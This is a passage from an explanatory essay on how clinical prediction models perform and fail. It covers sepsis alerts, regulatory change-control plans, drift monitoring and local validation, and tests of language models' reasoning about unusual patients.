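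The usual method takes one score per hospitalisation. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. However, staff don't know when the eight hours before sepsis have begun. The method also ignores any false alarms that a septic patient set off before those eight hours. Patients without sepsis usually go home within hours, so they have less time to set off a false alarm.

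In the second method, the researchers checked each hour of a stay to see whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24.

They then simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can silence the alert that would have come just before the patient deteriorated. By contrast, Wong, Currey and colleagues advised hospitals to adopt silencing, because an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation at the four health systems. Both results can be true, since silencing interrupts nurses less often but also gives them less information.

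The Boston hospitals used the general version of the model, without local tuning, which probably explains some of its poor performance. Tuttle and colleagues cite a test of a locally trained version that reached an AUROC of 0.84 when the researchers counted individual predictions over the same eight hours. Their study also found weaker results in patients over 69, even by the more generous method. The AUROC for this group was 0.75, and the model flagged about a third of those who never developed sepsis.

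### Schizophrenia treatment in five trials

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve substantially within four weeks of starting treatment. They used data from five clinical trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 patients in total. These data are much cleaner than hospital records, whose messiness could explain why models fail to transfer. Clinical trials follow a written protocol and measure symptoms on standard scales at fixed times.

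The models predicted outcomes well in the trial that supplied their training data, but did no better than chance in the other trials. Training them on several trials combined didn't help them predict the results of a trial that had been left out, even though more varied data is a standard remedy for brittleness.

Several explanations are possible. The trials recruited different kinds of patients, and a feature linked to improvement in one group may not have been linked to it in another. A model trained on only a few hundred patients can also fit accidental patterns. Or the features that trials record may be poor predictors of who will respond, in which case a better algorithm would not help. The study covers one disorder and five trials, so it doesn't rule out a model that works across trials, perhaps with other kinds of data. But it makes a good result from a single trial weak evidence for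 using a model in the clinic, even if the researchers tested the model on patients held back from training.

Even if the predictions had been accurate, they would not have been enough for a doctor choosing between two drugs, because some patients improve on either drug or without any drug. The doctor would still need a prediction under intervention, meaning an estimate of how the patient would do on each drug.

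### Models that kept their accuracy

Other models have lost little or no performance in new settings. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 studies of models for intensive care, only 14 of which included external validation. On outside patients, one model's AUROC fell from 0.902 to 0.889, another's from 0.87 to 0.84, and a third's from 0.787 to 0.656, while a fourth's rose from 0.940 to 0.951. The study of the fourth model also reported a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, which is impossible at an AUROC of 0.94 unless the figures come from different data. The reviewers judged 44 of the 47 studies to be at high risk of bias, so even the encouraging results may be unreliable.

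A team that includes staff of the software company Dedalus HealthCare studied models for delirium (sudden confusion), sepsis and acute kidney injury in German hospitals. The models' average AUROC at discharge was 0.948 on old records and 0.942 in live use. The company had trained a separate model for each hospital, so this is evidence that performance on stored records can carry over to daily use, but it doesn't show that a model trained at one hospital would work at another.

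In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether the performance of these models changes over time. They trained the models on earlier years of data from a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre, and tested them on later years up to 2021. The AUROCs did not change significantly, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. The calibration of the sepsis and delirium models drifted somewhat, but too little to affect their estimated usefulness for decisions.

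The developers had also tried to prevent leakage. Before training, they removed features that clinicians on the team said typically appear only after a doctor suspects the condition, along with tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients. Other developers could copy this sensible precaution, but its success is hard to judge because the sepsis and delirium diagnoses came from discharge codes, which don't record when the condition began. An AUROC at discharge resembles the first row of Kamran's table, where the Epic model also appeared to perform well.

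Mount Sinai in New York trained its delirium model at one hospital, partly on clinicians' notes, then ran it live at a second, Mount Sinai Morningside, without retraining. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.91 at the second, although their patients differed in age, ethnicity, reason for admission and how many had dementia. But both hospitals belong to the same health system, so they may use similar software and write notes in similar ways, and the study covered only patients aged 60 and over outside intensive care.

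After the launch at Morningside, the monthly share of patients in whom staff detected delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. Delirium is easy to overlook, so many of the additional diagnoses were probably real cases that staff would have missed. About three in four flagged patients did not have delirium. The study did not find shorter stays or fewer complications, so the benefit so far is more diagnoses.

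### Do patients do better?

Showing that an alert helped patients requires comparing them with similar patients treated without it, ideally in a randomised trial. The accuracy figures so far do not provide this comparison.

The original Epic model did well in such a trial. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) studied 598 patients whom it had flagged in MetroHealth's emergency department. For about half of them, chosen at random, staff saw the flag and a pharmacist received a notification, while the flag stayed hidden for the rest. Patients whose flags were visible received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Epic's director of nursing informatics discussed the result in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, a few weeks after the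 critical Michigan study.

Although the trial was small and took place at one hospital, it complicates the assessment of the model. An alert that arrives after the doctor already suspects the illness doesn't help with the diagnosis, but it may speed up treatment if it also reaches the pharmacist who prepares the drug. Emergency patients may also have been easier for the model to assess than Michigan's inpatients.

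The best-known success is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Clinicians confirm or dismiss each of its sepsis alerts. Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians in five hospitals evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. This is a far better response than most drug alerts receive. Adams and colleagues (2022) examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. The adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among the rest.

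That difference is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which Scientific American reported under the headline *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*. The headline goes beyond the evidence, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. The study compared patients whose clinicians responded quickly with patients whose clinicians did not. Clinicians are more likely to respond quickly when the signs are clear or the ward is quiet, and either could improve a patient's chances by itself. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they could not adjust for everything a doctor notices at the bedside. The result supports acting promptly on a good alert, but it does not show how many of these patients would have died in a hospital without TREWS.

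In 2026 the Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health, a company with origins at Johns Hopkins, as STAT reported in *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California, San Diego, returns "indeterminate" instead of a score when a patient's data look too unlike its training data. MYCIN could not do this for cholera. Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared patients before and after two emergency departments adopted COMPOSER and estimated that the death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. They accounted for existing trends but did not randomly assign use of the model, so some other change in those departments could have contributed.

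The strongest evidence that a sepsis alert saves lives comes from a much simpler tool than the Epic model. Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced electronic screening in random order across 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Among some 60,000 patients, screening reduced the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days by about 15%. Wong, Currey and colleagues rank this three-sign score below the revised Epic model for accuracy, but their study was not designed to test whether the Epic model reduces deaths, and no comparable trial has yet shown that it does.

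Hospitals also use alerts for deterioration from any cause. Kaiser Permanente, the employer of the Modesto nurse who complained of false positives, introduced an alert programme in stages at 19 hospitals. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed each alert and called the ward only if they thought it warranted a response. Escobar and colleagues (2020) found that, after adjustment, patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days where the programme was running than where it had not yet started.

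Nahass and colleagues (2026) studied a system that leaves out this human check and notifies the rapid response team automatically. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports that inpatient deaths were lower and the team went out more often with the automatic notifications. Other changes at the hospital may explain some of this association. If the notifications did reduce deaths, it may be partly because nurses no longer had to decide whether to summon senior colleagues for a patient who only might be getting worse. A false alarm sends the team to examine a patient who is well, which takes time but does not commit the patient to any treatment.

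## 2019 to 2026: frozen approvals, monitoring and updating

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's committee could switch off Epic's sepsis alerts but could not repair the underlying model, because it belonged to Epic. Epic had released the model without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, so the company was free to change it, but did not do so until 2022. Makers of FDA-cleared software have less freedom, because the agency clears a particular version and a significant change generally needs a new application.

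### Why regulators cleared fixed versions

Early AI devices used locked algorithms, which give the same output for the same input until the maker releases a new version. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new patients' data. FDA described this difference in an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, and asked how it should regulate software that changes.

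Regulators can test a locked algorithm and know that hospitals will receive what they tested. If two hospitals bought the same adaptive product, they would soon be running different algorithms, and the maker's test results would no longer apply to either one. If a patient is harmed, investigators can also run the same locked version on the same data, reproduce its output and find every other hospital that uses it.

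But locking a model also preserves its errors. A maker may discover that its model overestimates risk because treatment has improved, and a simple recalibration that changes only two numbers may correct this. If that change requires new tests, paperwork and months of review, the maker has a reason to keep the old version. A single cleared version also cannot be tuned to each hospital's patients, as Epic's revised sepsis model later was.

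### Agreeing on changes in advance

In 2019, the FDA proposed reviewing some changes to AI medical software before they were made. A maker would describe what it expected to change (the "pre-specifications") and how it would make and test each change (the "algorithm change protocol") (Mulero, *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD*, 2019). The proposal imposed no requirements, and the agency acknowledged that it might need new legal powers (Covington, *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software*, 2019). Congress granted them in December 2022.

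The two documents became one, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA published draft guidance on these plans in April 2023, final guidance on 4 December 2024 and a revised version on 18 August 2025 (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application for each one.

Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a plan. The first describes each planned modification. The second gives the method, including which data the maker will use, how it will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve and how users will learn of the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

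The 2019 paper illustrated the idea with an imaginary intensive care monitor that reads heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the maker could retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it stayed at least as sensitive to real instability. If the retrained version could also predict instability, the maker could not advertise that ability without FDA review, because prediction would be a new use for the device.

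A plan for future changes removes much of the drawback of a locked product, but only for changes that somebody foresaw. In the pandemic, a plan to retrain on recent patients could have helped, but a plan to add new scanner models would not have. Makers also don't have to submit a plan, so a product can stay locked for as long as its maker likes. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA's reminder that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

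The European Union adopted a similar idea in its AI Act of 2024, under which a change to a learning system does not count as a "substantial modification" if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. The Act's requirements for AI in medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027. Separate device rules already require makers of most higher-risk products to get significant changes approved by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority designates to assess such products.

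### Monitoring without outcomes

An agreed way to update a model is of little use if nobody notices that it needs updating. The most direct check is to compare predictions with what happened to patients, but that means waiting two weeks to check a prediction of death within two weeks, and possibly years to learn whether a scan missed a cancer. In the meantime, a hospital can compare the model's recent outputs with those from a period when the model was working well.

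Statisticians call this a two-sample test. One common version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar patients from different periods are with how similar patients from the same period are. For example, suppose software sorts predicted risks into three bands and scores two patients' similarity as 1 if they are in the same band and 0 if not.

| Predicted risk | Reference period | Recent weeks |
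|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 50% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 20% |

Two random patients from the reference period share a band with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. For two recent patients the figure is 0.38, and for one patient from each period it is 0.43. Then:

MMD² = similarity within reference + similarity within recent − 2 × similarity between them

This gives 0.54 + 0.38 − 0.86 = 0.06. If the shares had stayed the same, the result would be zero. Real systems use a similarity score that falls gradually as the difference between two predictions grows. To find out whether 0.06 could be due to chance, the software shuffles the patients between the two periods many times and recalculates. If fewer than one shuffle in 100 produces a difference this large, the p-value is below 0.01 and the system reports a shift.

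The test responds to anything that changes the model's outputs, such as sicker patients, a new laboratory method or a broken data feed. It cannot detect a pure concept shift. Suppose treatment improves and half as many high-risk patients die, but the share of patients in each of the three bands stays the same. The MMD stays at zero even though the model now predicts twice as many deaths in the top band as occur. The test can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the model, for example when winter brings more seriously ill patients and the model scores them correctly.

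A statistically significant shift is not necessarily a large one. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 measurements, such as heart rate and creatinine, across one Swiss and two American intensive care databases. The two American databases differed significantly from each other on 29 measurements by every summary used, and from the Swiss database on only 18 and 19. But the differences were medium or large for only seven measurements between the American databases, compared with 18 and 16 in the Swiss-American comparisons. The American databases were the two largest, and with enough patients even differences too small to matter will be statistically significant.

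Changes in the mix of subgroups are even harder to detect. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) gives the example of a retinopathy model that developers validate across a broad mix of clinics but deploy mainly in hospitals with poorer cameras. The model may always have performed poorly on such images, but its average performance hid this. Monitoring the mix of patients and equipment would reveal the change, but hospitals often don't record the relevant feature.

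### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring on the records of 143,049 patients from the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their neural network predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. Of the several detectors they tried on artificial disturbances to the data, the one that applied the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs worked best.

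The detector found shifts between age groups and between patients admitted from different places, but not between men and women. It found a shift when a model moved from community to academic hospitals, but not when one moved from academic to community hospitals. It found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole. When the researchers looked at 14-day windows, they found a shift in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown, that a hospital checking once a year could have missed.

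At one hospital, the detector found changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots). Both shifts were associated with worse predictions for some patients, including a fall of 0.12 in AUROC for those with respiratory disease. This is the best argument for the method, because the detector flagged the shifts without waiting for patient outcomes. Some of the subgroup results may be due to chance, though, because the researchers examined many groups.

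The detector found no shift when two of the hospitals switched to the more sensitive troponin test in February 2015, although the switch changed what a positive result meant. The model may have hardly relied on troponin, in which case nothing was wrong, or its predictions may have kept the same spread while becoming less accurate for some patients. It is impossible to tell which happened from the outputs alone.

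Subasri's team then used the detector to trigger model updates. In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best configuration retrained the model on the previous 60 days of data, which allowed for the delay before outcomes appeared in the records. Retraining still requires outcomes, even when the detector doesn't.

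The paper reports that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic. Updating plausibly helped, but a gain that large is hard to believe. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or less, although the network scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in five broad groups of diagnoses.

### Testing the model at every hospital

A detector needs a reference period in which the model worked, and a hospital that has just bought a model has no such period. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and keep repeating the test while the model is in use. They call this recurring local validation. They took the idea from software companies, which routinely monitor and update the models they run.

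The hospital first tests the model on its past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", in which the software makes live predictions and stores them without showing them to staff. After comparing the predictions with outcomes, the hospital adjusts the model if necessary, switches it on and keeps checking it. The advantage of the silent phase over later checks is that nobody has acted on the predictions, so the model has not yet altered the outcomes used to judge it.

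Youssef and his co-authors consider external validation insufficient and perhaps unnecessary, especially for models that use "operational inputs", data about how a hospital delivers care. Patients, treatment and record-keeping differ so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai that they would want to know how a model could predict readmissions equally well in all three. They object to relying on tests from a similar hospital because nobody has a validated measure of similarity. Two hospitals can also treat the same kinds of patients with different equipment and routines.

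They make a strong case for local testing but dismiss external validation too quickly. A test at another hospital can expose a shortcut that local tests miss, such as a model's reliance on signs that an image came from Mount Sinai's ward scanners.

Small hospitals also see too few cases to detect a decline in a model's performance quickly. Suppose a hospital has 8,000 admissions a year, 2% of them with sepsis, and its model catches 60% of cases. A quarterly check would include about 40 patients with sepsis, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from roughly 45% to 75%. The hospital could not distinguish a real fall to 50% from chance. A full year's data would narrow the interval to about 52% to 68%, but by then the fault could be a year old. Hospitals of this size would do better to pool their results, although pooling would average over the local differences that the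 checks are meant to find.

### Adapting a sepsis model to a new hospital

If the local test goes badly, the hospital has to decide how to adapt the model. Tranchellini and colleagues compared the options using 216,536 intensive care stays from a Swiss hospital, an American hospital and a group of American hospitals. About 10,800 of the stays involved sepsis. The team trained three types of neural network at one site to predict sepsis six hours ahead, then moved each to another site, varying the amount of local data available.

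| Strategy | What the new hospital does | What it needs from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Runs the model unchanged | The model |
| Fine-tuning | Updates only the network's final layers on local data | The model |
| Retraining | Updates the whole network on local data | The model |
| Local training | Builds a new model from local data alone | Nothing |
| Fusion | Trains one model on both hospitals' data | Patient data |
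| Domain adaptation | Trains on both, with a penalty if the network represents the two hospitals' patients differently | Patient data |

(The researchers count fine-tuning and retraining as one strategy with two versions, which makes five.) In domain adaptation, the network minimises three quantities at once:

total error = error at first hospital + error at new hospital + λ × mismatch

The mismatch can be the same MMD that monitoring systems use, computed on the network's internal features instead of its outputs. A larger λ makes the network rely more on features that look alike in both places.

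A borrowed model is most useful when a hospital has little data. The table shows the results for one type of network on Swiss patients.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| From the single American hospital, unchanged | 0.676 |
| Trained on about 1,200 Swiss stays | 0.567 |
| Trained on about 2,400 Swiss stays | 0.679 |
| Trained on about 12,000 Swiss stays | 0.699 |
| Trained on about 24,000 Swiss stays | 0.748 |

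The Swiss hospital needed data from about 2,400 of its own patient stays to match the American model, and it did clearly better with ten times as many.

Fine-tuning, the usual method in earlier research, consistently did worse than the best alternatives. A likely reason is that it leaves the early layers unchanged, and those layers turn raw measurements into features. If the measurements themselves behave differently at the new hospital, changing only the final layer may not be enough. Subasri's team also updated only the final layer and found that it helped at six of the seven Toronto hospitals. The results are compatible, because Subasri's team compared the updated models with models that had no such adjustment, and the hospitals were all in one city.

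Tranchellini and colleagues base their advice on the number of local intensive care stays.

| Local stays | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining, followed by fusion |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Domain adaptation |
| More than 32,000 | Fusion or local training |

Most single hospitals will be in the first row. A 20-bed intensive care unit that is always full and has an average stay of four days would take more than four years to reach 8,000 stays, and by then its oldest records might describe outdated practice. Retraining also doesn't require the first hospital to share any patient data, although a vendor would have to allow changes to its model.

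The last row is the least certain. The Swiss database was too small to serve as a large local dataset, so every test in that row moved a model from Switzerland to the United States. The Swiss database was also the smallest source of outside data, and large hospitals might gain more from a larger or closer source. The researchers call their cut-offs pragmatic and expect them to vary with how common sepsis is and how good the records are. They measured how well the models ranked patients, not whether the predicted risks were right, so a hospital that follows the table still has to check calibration.

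Even when trained on all the local data, the networks had AUROCs of only 0.70 to 0.77. Adapting a model can recover much of the performance it loses at a new site, but only as far as the information in the records allows.

### How often anyone checks

Many hospitals do at least some local testing. Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals, 65% of which used AI or other predictive models. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to run these checks. The answers don't show how thorough the checks were or whether anyone repeated them.

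There is less evidence about what happens after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on clinical AI after the development stage and found little direct evidence on live monitoring, most of it from radiology and wealthy countries. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system once it was live.

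Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" at launch, but 12 studies cannot establish that. Researchers often write up a project soon after it starts and may not describe arrangements that continue afterwards. Some hospitals do have continuing oversight, such as Michigan's committee. But if formal oversight were routine, it would probably appear in at least one or two of the 12 studies.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) counts the public evidence up to 5 December 2025 for FDA-authorised devices.

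| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Linked to a peer-reviewed publication of the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested mainly on outcomes that matter directly to patients | 3 | 0.2% |

Such outcomes include death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to work. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy instead. Nearly three-quarters of the trials had 500 participants or fewer, and companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, but only three of those had a registered trial.

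The main reason is that most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older product may have had no trial either. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit, so a company has little to gain from an expensive trial that might fail.

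The count probably misses some evidence, because the search for trials relied mainly on links in the FDA's summaries, which might not include a hospital's test of a device years later. Some devices also do such limited jobs, like measuring the volume of a heart chamber, that a trial of survival would be excessive. Neither point comes close to explaining why the count is only three. The paper also cites an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Early faults are therefore common enough to justify close attention in the first months, when a hospital has the least local data.

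### The risks of updating

Updating a model more often only partly solves the problem of it going out of date. Neural networks are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new patients erases what a network learned from earlier ones. A model retrained on two months of coronavirus patients might do worse when ordinary pneumonia returned. A network can also overfit, learning accidental patterns in a small recent sample. Subasri's team saw both problems when they trained the model for too long at each update. Retraining can also build the effects of the model's own advice into the next version.

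False alarms lead to unnecessary updates. A daily test with a threshold of 0.01 will report a shift on three or four days a year even if nothing changes. When each test covers the previous 14 days, false alarms tend to come in runs, which makes them look more convincing.

An update can cause problems even when it improves accuracy. Suppose the old version is right for 800 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 830. The new version might have corrected 80 errors and introduced 50 new ones. Nurses who had learned when to distrust the old version would have no warning about those 50 patients. In experiments with online workers, Bansal and colleagues (2019) found that such unexpected errors could make people and model perform worse together, even though the updated model was more accurate. Frequent updates also weaken the evidence from trials, since a three-year trial may test a version that no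 hospital still uses by the time it ends.

These risks are a reason to monitor models continuously but update them only after someone has looked for the cause of a change in the data. In Tranchellini's study, values for band neutrophils, an immature type of white blood cell, ran from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others, perhaps because the laboratories reported them differently. If a hospital's readings suddenly changed like that, an automatic system would retrain the model on the altered numbers. A technician who recognised the new format could convert the values without changing the model.

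## 2023 to 2026: language models and the unusual patient

A sepsis score has a fixed list of inputs, so a fact that is not on the list, such as the presence of a dialysis catheter, cannot change the result. A large language model works on ordinary text, so a nurse can type in whatever seems important about the patient. The rare, decisive fact in a broken-leg case can therefore reach the software, which was impossible with most earlier systems, but it helps only if it changes the model's answer.

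### Rigidity without written rules

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in large amounts of text. In medical textbooks and exam questions, a description of a drowsy patient on blood thinners is often followed by a head scan and a suspected brain bleed. Each time this pattern occurs, training strengthens the association. The model can then behave as though it were following a rule that links blood thinners to brain bleeds, even though nobody wrote one.

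Later training rewards answers that people find helpful. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue that neither stage of training teaches a model that some medical mistakes are much worse than others. A missed haemorrhage does far more harm than an unnecessary scan, so the safest next step often depends on an unlikely diagnosis, but the model has learned to produce likely text.

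Psychologists call fixation on a familiar solution the Einstellung effect. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water-jar puzzles. Given jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, people can measure out 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring off the first jar's volume once and the third's twice. After several puzzles with this solution, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. Most used the same three-jar method, although they only had to fill the first jar and pour off 3 units.

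### The patient with no brain

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*, wrote exam questions that set this kind of trap. One describes a lethargic 40-year-old man with an invented condition, "Nobrain syndrome". He has no brain, brainstem, eyes or limbs. He is on life support and takes warfarin and aspirin, which both make bleeding more likely. An EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, does not show a rhythm that healthy people normally have. The question asks what to do immediately and offers five choices:

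- a CT scan to look for bleeding in the skull
- an MRI scan to look for a stroke
- another EEG
- more information about his history
- plasma and vitamin K, which reverse the effect of warfarin

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, chose plasma and vitamin K, with the explanation that the lethargy and abnormal EEG suggested bleeding in the skull. The correct answer is to get more history. A man without a brain cannot have a brain bleed or a normal EEG, and he may have been lethargic for years. Plasma and vitamin K could also harm him, since reversing warfarin can allow a clot to form.

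A follow-up study, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, sets out the logic of the trap:

The default is to suspect a brain bleed when a patient takes blood thinners. This patient has no brain, and a brain bleed requires one, so the patient does not have a brain bleed.

This has the same structure as Meehl's story of the professor and the cinema. The blood thinners correspond to the professor's usual habits, and the missing brain corresponds to his hip cast. Meehl's equation had no variable for the cast, whereas GPT-4o was given the decisive fact and still produced the usual answer.

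No doctor will ever meet this patient, and calling him "lethargic" hardly makes sense. The question is deliberately absurd so that a model cannot have memorised the answer from earlier cases. As a result, it tests only whether the model can work out the consequences of a stated fact, which is one part of treating an unusual patient. In another question, a little closer to practice, a man who has lived his whole life on a space station and has a normal blood pressure of about 90/60 seems to be asleep. His pulse is 40 and his blood pressure is 75/59. The right first step is to try to wake him, but GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure.

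### From 50% to 75% in a year

The full test, called mARC, has 100 multiple-choice questions. Kim's team kept a question only if at least two of three physicians considered it reasonable for a new medical graduate. In 53 questions, one option was to seek more information.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and OpenAI's o1 at 48%, and several others did no better than guessing. The models were also overconfident. Kim's team asked them each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and the models repeated the same answer more consistently than their accuracy justified.

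About a year later, Shidara and colleagues gave mARC to newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus did best, at 75%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' score. Models that did not reason in steps still did poorly.

The researchers then looked at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus was consistently right on 11, consistently wrong on five and inconsistent on four. The top five models were consistently right on 55% to 70% of these questions, while the physicians averaged 36%.

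That last comparison is unfair to the physicians because it includes only questions that at least three of five physicians missed, which caps their score at 40%. A new group of physicians would probably do better on the same 20 questions. Still, the models' answers show that they do not share all of the physicians' blind spots.

The overall result also has limits. With only five physicians, the 95% confidence interval for their average score runs from 55% to 75%, so the finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a real gap in either direction. The physicians had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds per question. Kim's team had also put the questions online in early 2025, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them. Even so, it would be wrong to cite the 2025 scores to describe what current models can do.

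### Pairs of almost identical patients

A test published in the same month as the follow-up had much worse results. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases for *MedEinst*. Each pair has a standard case and an altered version in which a few details change the correct diagnosis. For example, a patient with fever, a sore throat and aching muscles might have flu in the first version and an early HIV infection in the second.

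The cases came from DDXPlus, a large dataset of synthetic patients. Chen's team selected patients whose two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable by the dataset's own figures. A language model turned each list of symptoms into a story in the patient's words, then replaced the details that pointed to the first diagnosis with details that pointed to the second. The team kept the original and altered cases as a pair if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) rated the altered case as fitting its new diagnosis. Four physicians also examined 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1%.

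The table converts the results for three models into numbers per 1,000 pairs.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the standard case | 457 | 464 | 579 |
| Right on the standard case | 543 | 536 | 421 |
| Of these: kept the old diagnosis in the altered case | 282 | 326 | 181 |
| Of these: gave the correct new diagnosis | 158 | 110 | 124 |
| Of these: gave some other diagnosis | 103 | 100 | 116 |

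GPT-5 therefore kept the old diagnosis in 52% of the pairs where it had solved the standard case. It solved both versions in only 16% of all pairs, which was still the best result of any single model. In more than 35% of the errors that Chen and colleagues analysed, GPT-5 did not mention the decisive symptom. In the others, it mentioned the symptom but analysed it too little or explained it away.

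Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are, if anything, more prone to the Einstellung effect, because they have learned the usual patterns so well. Their data only partly support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro often kept the old diagnosis, but Baichuan-M2-32B, a much smaller medical model, did so more often (66%).

They also built a program that makes a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, list the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis. The program subtracts points when an expected sign of the disease is missing, as INTERNIST-1 did in 1982. With the program, the model solved both versions in 242 of every 1,000 pairs, up from 119. Some of that gain came from practice on other cases from the same synthetic collection, with GPT-5 correcting the mistakes. Without the practice, the number was 199.

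### Why the two tests disagree

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched physicians on mARC, but on MedEinst, when it diagnosed the standard case correctly, it gave the same diagnosis for the second case in the pair 61% of the time. Since the same model produced both results, the difference must lie largely in the tests.

mARC and MedEinst require different skills. A mARC question contains one glaring fact that rules out the usual answer, followed by a short list of choices that often includes requesting more information. A model that works through the facts one by one has a good chance of detecting the conflict. In MedEinst, the decisive details look ordinary, and the model has to identify which of two similar diseases they favour.

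MedEinst can also count ignorance as fixation. Suppose a model cannot tell two diseases apart and always names the more common one. When the common disease is the answer to the standard case, the model will get that case right and then wrongly give the same diagnosis for the altered case. MedEinst counts that as the Einstellung effect, in which habit overrides better knowledge, even though the model never had that knowledge. GPT-5 missed 46% of the standard cases, so it clearly had trouble telling many of these diseases apart. Part of that difficulty comes from the selection of near-ties, and part may come from the synthetic cases, whose symptoms follow the collection's probabilities rather than those of real clinics.

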